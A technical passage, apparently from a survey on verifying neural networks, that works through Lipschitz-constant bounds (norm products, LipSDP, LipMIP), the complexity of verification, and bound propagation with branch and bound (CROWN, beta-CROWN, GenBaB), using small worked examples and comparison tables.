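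These lower bounds do not apply to methods that read the network's weights. For example, if all the weights in the last layer are zero, such a method can immediately determine that the output is constant.

### Does the cost depend on the size of the network?

Ruan and colleagues write that DeepGO's performance is "not dependent on the size of the network". This is true of the number of evaluations if n, K, ε and the shape of the score stay the same, because the search uses nothing else about the network. This is attractive when only one or two inputs vary and the network has millions of units.

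A larger network takes longer to analyze because each evaluation runs the whole network. Size can also affect K. The simplest proved constants multiply one factor per layer, so adding a layer with a factor of 2 doubles K. With eight varying inputs, doubling K multiplies the number of boxes in a uniform split by 256. The smallest valid constant may grow much less, but the search can only use the constant that the analyst has proved.

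Ruan and colleagues also claim that their problem is NP-complete in the number of varying inputs, and that the number of hidden units does not matter. A yes-or-no problem is in NP if every "yes" has a short proof that a computer can check in polynomial time. It is NP-hard if an efficient algorithm for it would give efficient algorithms for every problem in NP, and NP-complete if it is both in NP and NP-hard. The range problem can be turned into a yes-or-no problem by asking whether w falls below a given threshold anywhere in the box.

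The hardness half uses 3-SAT, a standard NP-complete problem. It asks whether some assignment of true and false to n variables satisfies a list of clauses, each of the form "a or b or not c". Ruan and colleagues build a network with one input per variable, where a positive input means true and a negative input means false. For the clause above, the network computes

ReLU(a) + ReLU(b) + ReLU(−c),

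which is positive exactly when the signs of the inputs make at least one of the three parts true. The score w is minus the smallest clause value. It is therefore negative when the inputs satisfy every clause, and zero otherwise.

The construction works, but the paper wrongly states that the formula is satisfiable if and only if w cannot reach 0. Setting all inputs to 0 always gives w = 0, so by that test no formula would be satisfiable. The correct test is whether w ever falls below 0.

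With this correction, the reduction proves something stronger than they claim. Over inputs between −1 and 1, the minimum of w is 0 if the formula is unsatisfiable and at most −1 if it is satisfiable, because inputs of exactly ±1 make every satisfied clause worth at least 1. A tolerance of 0.5 is enough to distinguish these cases. If each clause has three different variables, K = √3 is also valid, regardless of the total number of variables. So the problem remains NP-hard with this large a tolerance and this small a constant, including for methods that use the weights. *Complexity of Injectivity and Verification of ReLU Neural Networks* (2024) proves that finding a violation is NP-hard even for networks with one hidden layer and one output.

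Sälzer and Lange (2022), in *Reachability in Simple Neural Networks*, accept that the problem is NP-complete but criticise the published proofs, including the one by Ruan and colleagues. They object that replacing numbers by their signs fails when a network adds them, since 2 + (−3) is negative and 2 + (−1) is positive, although −3 and −1 have the same sign. The objection doesn't affect the construction above because it only adds ReLU outputs, which are never negative, so their sum is positive exactly when at least one of them is.

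The argument that the problem is in NP has more serious flaws. Ruan and colleagues guess which inputs need to change and in what order, then run the one-dimensional search on each, from the last to the first. If this means one search per input with the others held fixed, it can miss the minimum. Take

w(x₁, x₂) = 2|x₁ − x₂| − x₁ − x₂

on the unit square, starting from (0, 0). Increasing either input alone raises the score, so both searches stay at 0 in either order. The minimum is −2, at (1, 1), and reaching it requires changing both inputs together. If the argument instead means a full nested search, the answer is correct but the number of runs is exponential in n.

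Even the search over one input isn't polynomial in the number of digits needed to write the problem down, which is the standard measure of problem size in complexity theory. Its worst-case number of evaluations is proportional to K/ε. A tolerance of 2⁻¹⁰⁰ takes about a hundred binary digits to write, but a flat score would need on the order of 2¹⁰⁰ evaluations.

Sälzer and Lange give a correct proof for networks built from ReLUs or other piecewise linear units. They guess whether each ReLU is on or off. Fixing these choices makes the network linear, so linear programming can check in polynomial time whether a permitted input produces both the guessed on/off pattern and the required output. The guess has one entry per ReLU, so it grows with the number of hidden units, the dependence DeepGO was supposed to avoid. The proof also shows that the problem takes polynomial time if the number of ReLUs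 stays below a fixed limit, however many inputs vary. It doesn't cover sigmoid networks, which DeepGO also accepts.

"NP-complete with respect to the number of inputs" has no standard meaning, because NP-completeness concerns the length of the whole problem description. Parameterised complexity treats the number of inputs, n, separately. The question is then whether some algorithm runs in time g(n) multiplied by a polynomial in the size of the network, where g can be any function, even an exponential one. The running time of such an algorithm would grow faster than polynomially only in the number of inputs, much as Ruan and colleagues suggest.

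*Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification* (Froese, Grillo and colleagues, 2025) proves, under standard assumptions, that no such algorithm exists for exact verification of ReLU networks. For a fixed number of layers, the running time must grow roughly as the size of the network raised to a power proportional to n. Listing all the regions on which the network is linear achieves this running time, so the paper calls that method essentially optimal. A network with two inputs and one hidden layer of 1,000 ReLUs has at most about 500,000 such regions, and this maximum grows as the square of the number of ReLUs.

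This result is compatible with DeepGO's count of evaluations, which depends on K/ε. Adding a few digits to a network's weights can make K enormous, and an exact yes-or-no answer may need a very small ε when the minimum is close to the threshold. The formula uses n, K and ε and omits the number of neurons, but Froese and colleagues' result implies that K/ε must grow quickly with network size for some networks with few inputs.

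## Proving an upper bound on a network's Lipschitz constant

The searches described so far take K as given. The examples used K = 2 for V, whose best constant is 1, without showing how to prove that 2 is a valid upper bound. Most proofs start from the network's weights.

### Multiplying the norms of the layers

*Intriguing properties of neural networks* (Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues, 2013) gave the simplest bound. When two inputs pass through a layer, the bias cancels in their difference, and multiplying by the weight matrix W stretches the Euclidean length of that difference by at most a factor of ‖W‖, the largest singular value of W. Applying a ReLU never increases this length. The product of the norms of all the weight matrices is therefore a valid Lipschitz constant for the network, in the Euclidean norm and for all inputs.

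The first layer of V maps x to (x, −x), which multiplies distances by √2, so its norm is √2. The second layer adds its two inputs and also has norm √2. The product of the norms is 2, the K used earlier. For T, the product is √2 × √5 ≈ 3.16, but the best Lipschitz constant is 1.

Two refinements can tighten the bound without extra computation. If only a few inputs vary, the analyst can delete the first matrix's columns for the fixed inputs. If the score is the difference between two classes' outputs, the last factor can be the norm of the difference between those classes' rows in the last matrix. *A Formally Verified Robustness Certifier for Neural Networks (Extended Version)* (2025) uses the second refinement for each pair of classes.

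In *Lipschitz regularity of deep neural networks*, Scaman and Virmaux (2018) compute the spectral norm ‖W‖ of each weight matrix W with the power method, which repeatedly multiplies a vector v by W and its transpose, rescales v to length 1, and returns ‖Wv‖. The result never exceeds ‖W‖ and is usually slightly below it, so the product of these results across layers is not guaranteed to be an upper bound on the network's Lipschitz constant. A safe alternative is the square root of the product of W's largest absolute row sum and largest absolute column sum, which is always at least ‖W‖.

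The bigger problem is that the bound is loose. For the image classifier AlexNet, Szegedy and colleagues report bounds between 2.75 and 11 for the eight weight layers, which multiply to about 793,000 before counting the normalisation layers. They point out that a large bound does not show that a network is unstable, although a small one would show that it is stable.

The slack tends to multiply with depth. Feeding the output of V into another copy of V doesn't change the function, because the absolute value of |x| is |x|, but each extra copy doubles the product. Ten copies therefore have a product of 1,024 and a best constant of 1. The product covers the worst case, in which each layer receives its difference in the direction it stretches most. But the first layer of V sends every difference in the direction (1, −1), while the second layer stretches most in the direction (1, 1).

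Scaman and Virmaux estimate how loose the product bound is in an idealised case, where one direction dominates each weight matrix and these directions are random and independent. In wide networks, each activation layer then makes the product too large by a factor of about π, so five weight layers with four activation layers between them give a total factor of at least 97. Real layers are less extreme, and Scaman and Virmaux describe this factor as the best improvement one can hope for from their SeqLip method. For large layers, SeqLip uses a greedy search that can return too small a value, so its result for them is not a certified bound.

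*Improved Scalable Lipschitz Bounds for Deep Neural Networks* (2025) traces the looseness to the activations. The product is valid for any activation that never increases a difference, and it doesn't use the fact that a ReLU's slope lies between 0 and 1. Replacing the ReLUs in V with absolute values gives |x| + |−x| = 2|x|, whose best constant is 2. A method that assumes only that the activation never increases a difference therefore can't prove a bound below 2 for V.

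### LipSDP

Fazlyab, Robey and colleagues (2019), in *Efficient and Accurate Estimation of Lipschitz Constants for Deep Neural Networks*, use the slopes. For two inputs with difference d, let pᵢ be the change in the number entering ReLU i, and qᵢ the change in the number leaving it. Because the slope is between 0 and 1, qᵢ lies between 0 and pᵢ, or equivalently

qᵢ(pᵢ − qᵢ) ≥ 0.

In a network with one hidden layer, p = W₀d and the output changes by W₁q. LipSDP looks for a number ρ and multipliers λᵢ ≥ 0 such that, for all vectors d and q,

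‖W₁q‖² − ρ‖d‖² + 2·Σ λᵢqᵢ(pᵢ − qᵢ) ≤ 0.

Every term of the sum is nonnegative for changes that the network can produce. Dropping the sum therefore leaves ‖W₁q‖² ≤ ρ‖d‖², so K = √ρ is a valid Lipschitz constant.

The left side is a quadratic expression in d and q. Collecting its coefficients in a matrix, with the λᵢ on the diagonal of T and a semicolon between the two rows of blocks, gives

M = [−ρI, W₀ᵀT ; TW₀, W₁ᵀW₁ − 2T].

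The inequality holds for all d and q exactly when M has no positive eigenvalue. Since M is linear in ρ and T, finding the smallest ρ is a semidefinite program, a type of convex problem that solvers handle in polynomial time. For deeper networks, the method combines the constraints from all layers in one larger matrix.

For V, take ρ = 1 and both multipliers equal to 1. The left side becomes

(q₁ + q₂)² − d² + 2q₁(d − q₁) + 2q₂(−d − q₂) = −(d − q₁ + q₂)²,

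which is never positive. This proves K = 1, the best constant.

LipSDP does less well on T, where the smallest constant it can prove is 2. M doesn't contain the biases, so the method gives the same answer for T as for ReLU(x) − 2·ReLU(x + 0.5), which has slope −2 between −0.5 and 0. This slope never occurs in T, because the second ReLU is on only when the first is too.

Fazlyab and colleagues conclude from experiments on MNIST handwritten digits that LipSDP's bounds almost coincide with the true Lipschitz constants, because the bounds are close to a "naive lower bound", the norm of the product of all the weight matrices. This norm is the slope the network would have if every ReLU were on at once. It isn't a lower bound in general, since for ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x), which equals x and so has a Lipschitz constant of 1, the norm is 2. LipSDP's bound can never be below this norm, so the experiments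 show that LipSDP is nearly as tight as a method based only on slopes can be, but not how close its bounds are to the true constants.

Computation time grows quickly with width. In the variant with one multiplier per neuron, bounding a network with one hidden layer took 5 seconds with 500 neurons and 12 minutes with 3,000. Fazlyab and colleagues also bounded a network with 500 layers of 100 neurons in about 12 minutes, by cutting it into five-layer pieces and multiplying the constants of the pieces. This brings back some of the slack of the norm product, but only at the cuts. *ECLipsE* (2024) replaces the large semidefinite program with a sequence of small ones.

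LipSDP also requires each activation to act on one number at a time and have a bounded slope. *Novel Quadratic Constraints for Extending LipSDP beyond Slope-Restricted Activations* (2024) derives new constraints for activations such as MaxMin, which sorts its inputs in pairs.

### A variant that certifies false constants

Fazlyab and colleagues proposed three versions of LipSDP. One uses a single multiplier per layer, and another uses one per neuron. The most accurate, LipSDP-Network, adds constraints that couple pairs of neurons. Pauli, Koch and colleagues (2020) showed in *Training robust neural networks using Lipschitz bounds* that these constraints are invalid.

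For neurons 1 and 2, the extra constraint requires q₁ − q₂ to lie between 0 and p₁ − p₂, so if both inputs change by the same amount, both outputs must too. ReLUs can violate this. If one neuron's input rises from −2 to −1 and the other's from 0 to 1, the first output stays at 0 while the second rises by 1. The error in the original proof is that it uses the same function to describe the activation's behaviour around two different points.

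Pauli and colleagues' counterexample is the network

tanh(1 + x) + tanh(1 − x) − 0.5,

which closely follows the cosine between −π/2 and π/2. Its slope reaches about 0.93 in size. Both hidden neurons receive the same change, so the false constraint implies that the output never changes, and LipSDP-Network certifies any positive K, however small.

The other two versions are valid because their matrix T is diagonal. The 2026 review *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* presents the method with the set of multipliers from the original lemma, which was disproved, so anyone implementing LipSDP should check that T is diagonal.

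### Constants for a single box

A search over a box needs a Lipschitz constant only for that box. On [0, 1], the first ReLU of T is always on, so its slope is exactly 1. The second may have any slope s from 0 to 1, so the total slope 1 − 2s is between −1 and 1, and K = 1 is valid. On [−1, 0], both ReLUs return zero, so K = 0 is valid and one evaluation is enough for this flat stretch, where the earlier search used 127.

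Entesari and colleagues use LipSDP in this local form. They first bound the value entering each activation over the input box, then narrow that activation's range of slopes. They also multiply the score's coefficients into the last weight matrix, so the program bounds the score rather than the whole output vector.

In *Local Lipschitz Constant Computation of ReLU-FNNs*, Ebihara, Dai and colleagues (2023) add constraints that describe ReLUs more precisely and a test that can confirm that the computed bound is exact. Their semidefinite programs are intractable for networks with hundreds of ReLUs, so they first build a smaller network that gives the same outputs as the original near the input of interest.

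**Exact constants by integer programming.** Jordan and Dimakis compute the smallest valid Lipschitz constant on a box of inputs, with distances measured in the maximum norm or the sum norm. For a fixed pattern of on and off ReLUs, the gradient is a product of weight matrices in which the rows for the off ReLUs are set to zero. Their method, LipMIP, encodes the forward computation and the gradient as linear constraints with on/off variables, and a solver then maximises the gradient's size over the box.

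This works because a bound on the gradient along the straight line between two points limits how much the function can change between them. Jordan and Dimakis state the result for any open set, but it can fail if the line leaves the set. For example, ReLU(x) − ReLU(x − 1) is flat below 0 and above 1, but rises from 0 to 1 in between. LipMIP works with convex sets such as boxes, so the error doesn't affect it.

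A second difficulty is that the program can overestimate the Lipschitz constant when several ReLUs switch at the same input. For ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x), it may mark both ReLUs as on at x = 0 and return 2 instead of 1, which is still a valid upper bound but not exact. Jordan and Dimakis prove that such coincidences occur only in a negligible set of networks. In this example, a tiny change to one bias removes the coincidence.

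They then used the exact values to evaluate other methods. One test used a network with three hidden layers of 20 neurons that distinguishes the digits 1 and 7, on boxes of radius 0.1 around images. The other used a network with ten inputs and hidden layers of 20, 30 and 20 neurons, on the whole unit cube. One of the methods evaluated, FastLip, bounds each entry of the gradient layer by layer.

| Method | Valid on | Digits: excess over exact | Time (s) | Unit cube: excess over exact | Time (s) |
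|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LipMIP | The box | 0% | 69 | 0% | 39 |
| LipMIP without whole-number constraints | The box | 39% | 0.2 | 362% | 0.03 |
| FastLip | The box | 63% | 0.002 | 388% | 0.001 |
| LipSDP | All inputs | 114% | 21 | 39% | 2.7 |
| Norm product | All inputs | 213% | under 0.001 | 997% | under 0.001 |

The fast local methods give tighter bounds than LipSDP on small boxes, where many ReLUs can't switch between active and inactive. Most can switch on the full cube, and there LipSDP's bounds are much tighter. The comparison is somewhat unfair to LipSDP and the norm product, since a Euclidean constant must be multiplied by √n to hold in the maximum norm.

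With eight varying inputs, the number of boxes in a uniform split grows as K⁸. If the ratios from the digits test also held in this case, the norm product would need about 9,100 times as many boxes as the exact constant, and FastLip about 50 times as many. Two more milliseconds of computation would avoid most of the extra boxes.

Computing the exact constant to bound the score's range makes less sense, because the integer program for the range encodes only the forward computation, whereas LipMIP also encodes the gradient. If LipMIP is tractable on a box, computing the range directly probably is too. Exact constants are more useful for judging how tight other bounds are, or when one constant will be reused for many questions about the same region.

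**Bounding the gradient layer by layer.** Shi, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Efficiently Computing Local Lipschitz Constants of Neural Networks via Bound Propagation*, give up exactness to handle larger networks. They bound the inputs of every ReLU over the box to find which ReLUs are always on, always off, or undecided. Then they work backwards from the output, multiplying each ReLU's part of the gradient by 1 if the ReLU is always on, 0 if it is always off, and an unknown number between 0 and 1 if it is undecided.

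Suppose the gradient J arriving at an undecided ReLU is between −1.5 and 1.5. The older method RecurJac bounds the result only by the same interval. Shi and colleagues bound it between the lines 0.5J − 0.75 and 0.5J + 0.75, which are half as far apart and preserve the result's dependence on J. If time allows, they split the problem on undecided ReLUs and bound each case separately.

On a small network where LipMIP finished and gave an exact constant of 12.13, their bound without splitting was 12.28. The constants below are in the maximum norm and are averaged over boxes around 100 test images.

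| Network | Norm product | RecurJac | Shi and colleagues | Their time (s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 3 layers, fully connected | 3,257 | 1,091 | 397 | 52 |
| MNIST, 4 layers, convolutional | 80,240 | 12,515 | 5,459 | 60 |
| CIFAR-10, 6 layers, convolutional | 365 million | 12.5 million | 1.05 million | 30 |
| TinyImageNet, 6 layers, convolutional | 87 million | 714,000 | 25,100 | 137 |

LipMIP can return a valid bound if stopped early, but after two minutes on the first network its bound was 14,219, more than four times the norm product. No one has computed exact Lipschitz constants for the larger networks, so nobody knows how loose the bounds on them are.

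The improvements are large, but the constants may still be too big to be useful. If brightness runs from 0 to 1, one step in an 8-bit image is 1/255. When every pixel can change by one step, the CIFAR-10 constant gives a bound of about 4,100 on the change in an output, far more than the usual gap between class scores. The bound can be smaller when only a few pixels vary, because the gradient's size is a sum over only those pixels when input changes are measured in the maximum norm.

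Bounds on individual gradient entries can also establish the sign of a derivative. If the derivative with respect to one input is positive throughout the box, the minimum lies where that input is smallest, so the search can fix that input at its smallest value. For an income-prediction network, Shi and colleagues proved that, with a person's other features fixed, the score always rises with weekly working hours for 98 of 100 people and with age for 40.

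### How hard is the best constant to find?

Scaman and Virmaux prove that computing a network's smallest Euclidean Lipschitz constant over all inputs is NP-hard, even for ReLU networks with one hidden layer. They show that an efficient method would also efficiently minimise a concave quadratic function over a hypercube, a problem known to be hard.

Jordan and Dimakis's result that even approximation is hard applies to the maximum and sum norms. They show that finding the constant is at least as hard as finding the largest set of points in a graph with no two connected. Under the same standard assumption, it follows that no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee an answer within a factor of d^(1−c) of the best constant for any c > 0, where d is the size of the network's description. In the worst case, an efficient method may therefore be off by a factor of almost d.

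These results concern worst-case networks, so they don't rule out proving a good constant for a particular one. Checking a proof is also much easier than finding the best constant. Given ρ and T, a program only has to confirm that M has no positive eigenvalue. This check is worth doing because numerical solvers return solutions that may violate the condition slightly.

### Recurrent networks and attention

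A recurrent network reads a sequence one step at a time and carries a hidden state from each step to the next. Hamelbeck and Schiffer (2025), in *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification for Recurrent Neural Networks via Convex Relaxation*, fix the sequence length, write out the steps as the layers of a feedforward network, and apply a version of LipSDP. Their Euclidean Lipschitz constant covers changes to every input in the sequence and to the starting state. Covering the starting state matters for controllers that restart their predictions often, because the effect of a wrong starting state doesn't have time to fade.

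For a network that predicts water levels in connected tanks, the certified constant was about 1% above the largest sampled value on short sequences and about 30% above it on longer ones. A sampled value can't exceed the smallest valid Lipschitz constant, so the certified bounds are above that constant by at most these percentages. Using known limits on the inputs tightened the bounds only modestly. If a network amplifies small changes at every step, the constant grows without limit as the sequence gets longer, so Hamelbeck and Schiffer train their networks to be stable.

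Self-attention, the layer at the centre of transformer models, has a different problem. It replaces each item in a sequence by a weighted average of all items, and the weights depend on the items themselves. In the simplest case the items are two numbers, s and a, and the new value of the first is

y = (e^(s·s)·s + e^(s·a)·a) / (e^(s·s) + e^(s·a)).

At s = 0 the weights are equal, and the slope of y with respect to s is 1/2 + a²/4, which is 25.5 for a = 10 and 2,500.5 for a = 100. Since a can be arbitrarily large, no single constant is valid for all inputs, and a method that multiplies one global constant per layer can't produce a bound. On a box, a is limited and so is the slope. An analyst can therefore first bound the attention layer's inputs and then prove a local constant, which may grow with the square of that bound.

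### Networks with a small constant built in

Instead of measuring K after training, engineers can fix it in advance. Wei, Krishnamurthy and Khorrami (2026), in *Learning Robust Control Lyapunov Functions through Lipschitz Neural Networks*, build networks from layers that never increase Euclidean distance, then scale the input and the output by √γ each. The whole network then has the certified constant γ, whatever weights the training finds. They describe three kinds of layer:

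- Spectral normalisation divides each weight matrix by its norm.
- Orthogonal layers use matrices whose rows or columns are perpendicular and have length 1.
- Sandwich layers put a second matrix after the activation and choose both matrices together.

Sandwich layers have the form √2·AᵀΨ·σ(√2·Ψ⁻¹Bx + b), where σ is the activation, Ψ is a positive diagonal matrix and AAᵀ + BBᵀ = I. The proof that they never increase distance uses the same inequality as LipSDP. With Ψ = I, an input change d produces p = √2·Bd, and qᵢ(pᵢ − qᵢ) ≥ 0 gives ‖q‖² ≤ √2·qᵀBd. The squared output change is therefore

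2‖q‖² − 2‖Bᵀq‖² ≤ ‖d‖² − ‖d − √2·Bᵀq‖² ≤ ‖d‖².

V illustrates the benefit of the more complicated layer. Dividing both of V's matrices by their norms gives |x|/2, whose slope is only 1/2 in magnitude even though the certified constant is 1. A sandwich layer can represent |x| with the same certified constant. If B is the column (1, −1)/√2, and A has first column (1, 1)/√2 and second column zero, the layer's first output is ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x), which equals |x|.

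Pauli and colleagues enforce a chosen Lipschitz bound on ordinary layers by adding LipSDP's matrix condition as a training constraint. Their algorithm keeps two copies of the weights, one that fits the data and one that satisfies the condition, and gradually reduces the difference between them. The second copy is the one to deploy because the guarantee applies to it at every step.

Penalising large weights is a less reliable way to lower the Lipschitz constant. When Jordan and Dimakis tracked exact constants during training on a synthetic dataset, the usual penalty on squared weights produced a larger constant than no penalty. Training on adversarial examples lowered the constant most.

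A classifier's Lipschitz constant K can be made smaller without changing its accuracy, since dividing all scores by 1,000 divides K by 1,000 and leaves every prediction unchanged. But this also divides the margins by 1,000, so proving that they stay positive takes just as many evaluations. The search needs fewer evaluations only when K falls relative to the margin, and training for that can reduce accuracy. In Fazlyab and colleagues' experiments with two robust training methods, stronger settings lowered both the Lipschitz bound and test accuracy, although milder settings kept accuracy at 95% or more on MNIST. In regression and control, the output value itself matters, so rescaling introduces error, and Pauli and colleagues find that the fit generally gets worse as the permitted constant shrinks.

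Wei and colleagues accept that their networks can represent fewer functions than unconstrained ones. They consider the loss small for a Lyapunov function, because it remains valid when multiplied by a positive number. They suggest choosing a larger γ for the controller if the limit is too restrictive. In return, the fixed constant also lets them bound higher derivatives, and these bounds make their branch-and-bound verification much faster.

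## How linear bound propagation and mixed-integer programming prove their bounds

Lipschitz optimisation summarises the weights in one number, the Lipschitz constant K. Linear bound propagation and mixed-integer programming (MIP) instead use the individual weights and model the computation unit by unit. In a ReLU network, only the ReLUs are nonlinear, so they are the only source of difficulty.

Suppose the input p to a ReLU lies between l and u. If l ≥ 0, the ReLU is always on, and if u ≤ 0, it is always off. Otherwise it can be on or off, and linear bound propagation and mixed-integer programming handle this case differently.

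The simplest way to find l and u is interval arithmetic, which carries a lower and an upper limit through each layer. For T on [−1, 1], the first ReLU returns between 0 and 1 and the second between 0 and 0.5, so T = ReLU(x) − 2·ReLU(x − 0.5) lies between −1 and 1. The upper bound of 1 is looser than the true maximum of 0.5 because it combines the first ReLU's output at x = 1 with the second ReLU's output at some x below 0.5, and no single input produces both.

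### Two lines around each undecided ReLU

Linear bound propagation avoids some of this looseness by keeping track of how each unit depends on the input. Zhang, Weng and colleagues (2018), in *Efficient Neural Network Robustness Certification with General Activation Functions*, introduced the version called CROWN. It encloses the output q of an undecided ReLU between two lines:

a·p ≤ q ≤ u(p − l)/(u − l), for any a from 0 to 1

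The upper line joins the ReLU's values at the two ends of the interval. The lower line passes through the origin and has an adjustable slope a. By default, CROWN uses a = 1 if u ≥ |l| and a = 0 otherwise, which minimises the area between the lower line and the ReLU.

To get an upper bound on a score, CROWN works backwards from the output:

1. Write the score as a weighted sum of the last hidden layer's outputs.
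2. Replace each output that has a positive weight by its upper line, and each output that has a negative weight by its lower line.
3. Each line depends on a number p entering a ReLU. Write p as a weighted sum of the previous layer's outputs and collect the terms.
4. Repeat until only the network's inputs remain.

The result is a linear function A·x + d that is never below the score. Its maximum over a box with centre c and half-widths rᵢ is A·c + d + Σ|Aᵢ|rᵢ, so the last step needs no search. A lower bound works the same way with the two lines swapped.

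CROWN needs l and u for every ReLU to construct these lines, so it first runs the same procedure on each hidden layer in turn, treating that layer as the output. For m layers of n units, the total time grows as m²n³. Zhang and colleagues bounded networks with more than 10,000 neurons in about a minute on one processor core.

For the maximum of T, the first ReLU has weight 1 and gets its upper line, (x + 1)/2. The second has weight −2 and gets its lower line, a(x − 0.5). Together they give

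T(x) ≤ (0.5 − 2a)x + 0.5 + a.

The second ReLU's input runs from −1.5 to 0.5, so the default slope is a = 0, which gives a bound of 1, no better than the interval bound. With a = 0.25, x cancels and the bound is 0.75. No other slope does better, since the bound is 1 − a for smaller slopes and 3a for larger ones.

Later versions of CROWN search for good slopes by gradient ascent, a technique known as α-CROWN. The search can stop at any time because every slope between 0 and 1 gives a valid bound. A poor slope only loosens the bound, whereas a Lipschitz constant that is too small can make it invalid.

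Following the weights can give exact bounds even with the default slopes. One example is the chain of ten copies of V, whose norm product is 1,024. For the first copy, the upper lines (x + 1)/2 and (1 − x)/2 sum to 1, and the lower lines x and −x sum to 0, so CROWN proves the exact range [0, 1]. Every ReLU in the later copies is then always on or always off, so the bounds stay exact to the end. A sawtooth search with K = 1,024 would need several thousand evaluations to prove the minimum to within 0.01.

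Adding layers can also loosen the bounds. Suppose another layer computes ReLU(T(x) − 0.6), which is always 0. With the best slopes, linear bounds place T between −0.5 and 0.75, so the new ReLU's input appears to lie between −1.1 and 0.15. CROWN therefore treats a unit that is never active as undecided, and its upper bound on the output is 0.15, although the true value is 0. In a deep network, such errors accumulate from layer to layer.

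### Splitting on ReLU states

Branch and bound removes the looseness by splitting an undecided ReLU into two cases, on and off. In each case the ReLU is linear, so it needs no enclosing lines. Each case also restricts the inputs, but plain CROWN can't use this restriction because it maximises over the whole input box.

Splitting T on its second ReLU shows the problem. In the "on" case, x ≥ 0.5 and the ReLU returns exactly x − 0.5, so the bound becomes 1.5 − 1.5x. The bound's maximum over [−1, 1] is 3, at x = −1, which violates x ≥ 0.5.

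Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Beta-CROWN*, solve this with a multiplier β ≥ 0 for each split. Here they would add β(x − 0.5) to the bound. In the "on" case, x ≥ 0.5, so this term is never negative and the sum is still an upper bound on T. With β = 1.5, x cancels and the bound drops from 3 to 0.75. As with the slopes, any β ≥ 0 gives a valid bound, and they use gradient ascent to search for a good one.

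The bound of 0.75 is no better than before the split because the first ReLU kept its upper line for x between −1 and 1. Computing new limits for that ReLU in each case lowers the bound to 0.5. In the "on" case, x is at least 0.5, so the first ReLU is always on and T = 1 − x ≤ 0.5. In the "off" case, x is at most 0.5, so the first ReLU's upper line becomes (x + 1)/3, which is also at most 0.5. Wang and colleagues recompute such limits, but their formula uses only splits in earlier layers, so it doesn't help here, where both ReLUs of T are in the same layer. Splitting the input interval at x = 0.5 gives 0.5 directly, because the new limits apply to every unit.

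Splitting on the first ReLU proves T ≤ 0.5 without new limits. When that ReLU is off, T can't exceed 0. When it is on, T = x − 2·ReLU(x − 0.5), and since ReLU(x − 0.5) ≥ 0.5(x − 0.5), T ≤ x − (x − 0.5) = 0.5. So the choice of which ReLU to split matters even in a network with only two.

Some combinations of cases are impossible. In T, the first ReLU can't be off while the second is on, since that would require x ≤ 0 and x ≥ 0.5. Plain CROWN assigns this empty case a bound of 3 and can't discard it. With multipliers β₁ and β₂ on the two splits, the bound is the maximum of

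1 − 2x − β₁x + β₂(x − 0.5).

Setting β₂ = 2 + β₁ cancels x and leaves −β₁/2, which falls without limit as β₁ grows. No real output can satisfy all of these bounds, so the case must be empty. Wang and colleagues use this to prove that their method is complete for ReLU networks. Once the search has split every undecided ReLU, each case is either linear or detectably empty. N undecided ReLUs can produce up to 2ᴺ cases, though the search usually discards most of them early.

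If the limits l and u stay fixed, the best slopes and multipliers give the same bound as a linear programming solver. Finding them is faster than running the solver because graphics processors can bound many cases at once. Wang and colleagues compared their method with an older tool that uses the same branching rule but solves a linear program for each case. On 100 properties of a small CIFAR-10 image classifier, with a one-hour limit, the older tool averaged 1,021 branches in 2,368 seconds and timed out on 36% of the properties. Their method averaged about 510,000 branches in 226 seconds and timed out on 6%.

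Splitting also makes up for much of the looseness of a single pass. For an MNIST network with five layers of 100 units, CROWN alone proved 16% of 1,000 images robust, and the full method proved 69.9%. Attacks showed that at most 84.2% were robust. Wang and colleagues combined the two families of methods for these small networks, using 80% of the time budget to tighten the limits l and u with MIP.

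### Activations other than ReLU

Backward substitution works for any activation that two lines can enclose. CROWN encloses the S-shaped functions tanh, sigmoid and arctan with tangents and chords. For example, on an interval where the curve bends downwards, any tangent lies above the curve and the chord between its ends lies below it.

Splitting is harder for functions such as sine and sigmoid, which stay curved on both sides of any split, than for ReLU, which splits naturally at zero into two linear pieces. *Neural Network Verification with Branch-and-Bound for General Nonlinearities* (Shi, Jin and colleagues, 2024) presents GenBaB, which chooses the split point to minimise the total area between the upper and lower bounding lines on the two sides. It computes good split points for many intervals in advance and stores them in a table, so looking one up during verification takes almost no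 time.

Splitting an interval somewhere other than its midpoint often gives tighter bounds. On the interval from 0 to π/2, two parallel lines enclosing the sine must be at least 0.21 apart vertically. Splitting in the middle reduces this gap to 0.03 on the left, where the sine is nearly straight, but only to 0.07 on the right. A split slightly to the right of the middle gives a smaller total area between the lines.

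GenBaB also handles operations with several inputs, such as the multiplications in LSTMs (a type of recurrent network) and vision transformers. Splitting the range of one value can tighten the bounds on all the operations that use it. GenBaB chooses which value to split by estimating the gain from each candidate, reusing linear bounds it has already computed. On a network with four layers of 100 sine units, splitting raised the share of verified instances from 4% to 60%.

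GenBaB can shrink the gap between the bounds but may never close it, because the curve still bends after every split. If the true minimum lies exactly at the required threshold, the search may run forever, as a Lipschitz search can.

### Better splits and joint constraints

Much recent work aims to reduce the number of splits. In *Counterexample Guided Branching via Directional Relaxation Analysis in Complete Neural Network Verification*, Li, Song and Li (2026) consider splitting only ReLUs that contribute their upper line to the bound, because l and u fix that line completely, while gradient ascent can adjust the slope of the lower line. For the maximum of T, that is the first ReLU, whose split gives 0.5 at once.

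However, their actual score would not identify it. The score is the gap between the upper line and the ReLU at the input where the linear bound is worst, which their formula always places at a corner of the box. For T the corners are −1 and 1, where the first ReLU's upper line touches the ReLU, so the gap is zero and both units score zero. At x = 0.5, where the tightest linear relaxation has its maximum, the gap is 0.25. This failure should be less common in large networks, because when many inputs feed each ReLU, a corner of the box rarely puts a ReLU exactly at the end of its range.

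The experiments had mixed results. On one CIFAR-10 network, the new rule averaged 8 branches, compared with 1,699 for BaBSR, a standard rule that estimates the gain from each split. On a wider network, it averaged about 52,900 branches, compared with 33,500 for BaBSR, although its median was slightly lower. FSB, which tries out the most promising splits before choosing one, averaged the fewest branches in all four benchmarks, but it takes longer to make each choice.

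Another approach is to tighten the relaxation itself. Bounding each ReLU separately limits how tight the bound can be, a limit often called the convex relaxation barrier. For the maximum of T, this limit is 0.75. A constraint that links several ReLUs can give a tighter bound. If q₁ and q₂ are the outputs of T's two ReLUs, then q₁ ≤ q₂ + 0.5 for every x, so T = q₁ − 2q₂ ≤ 0.5 − q₂ ≤ 0.5. This bound is the exact maximum of T, and proving it requires no splitting.

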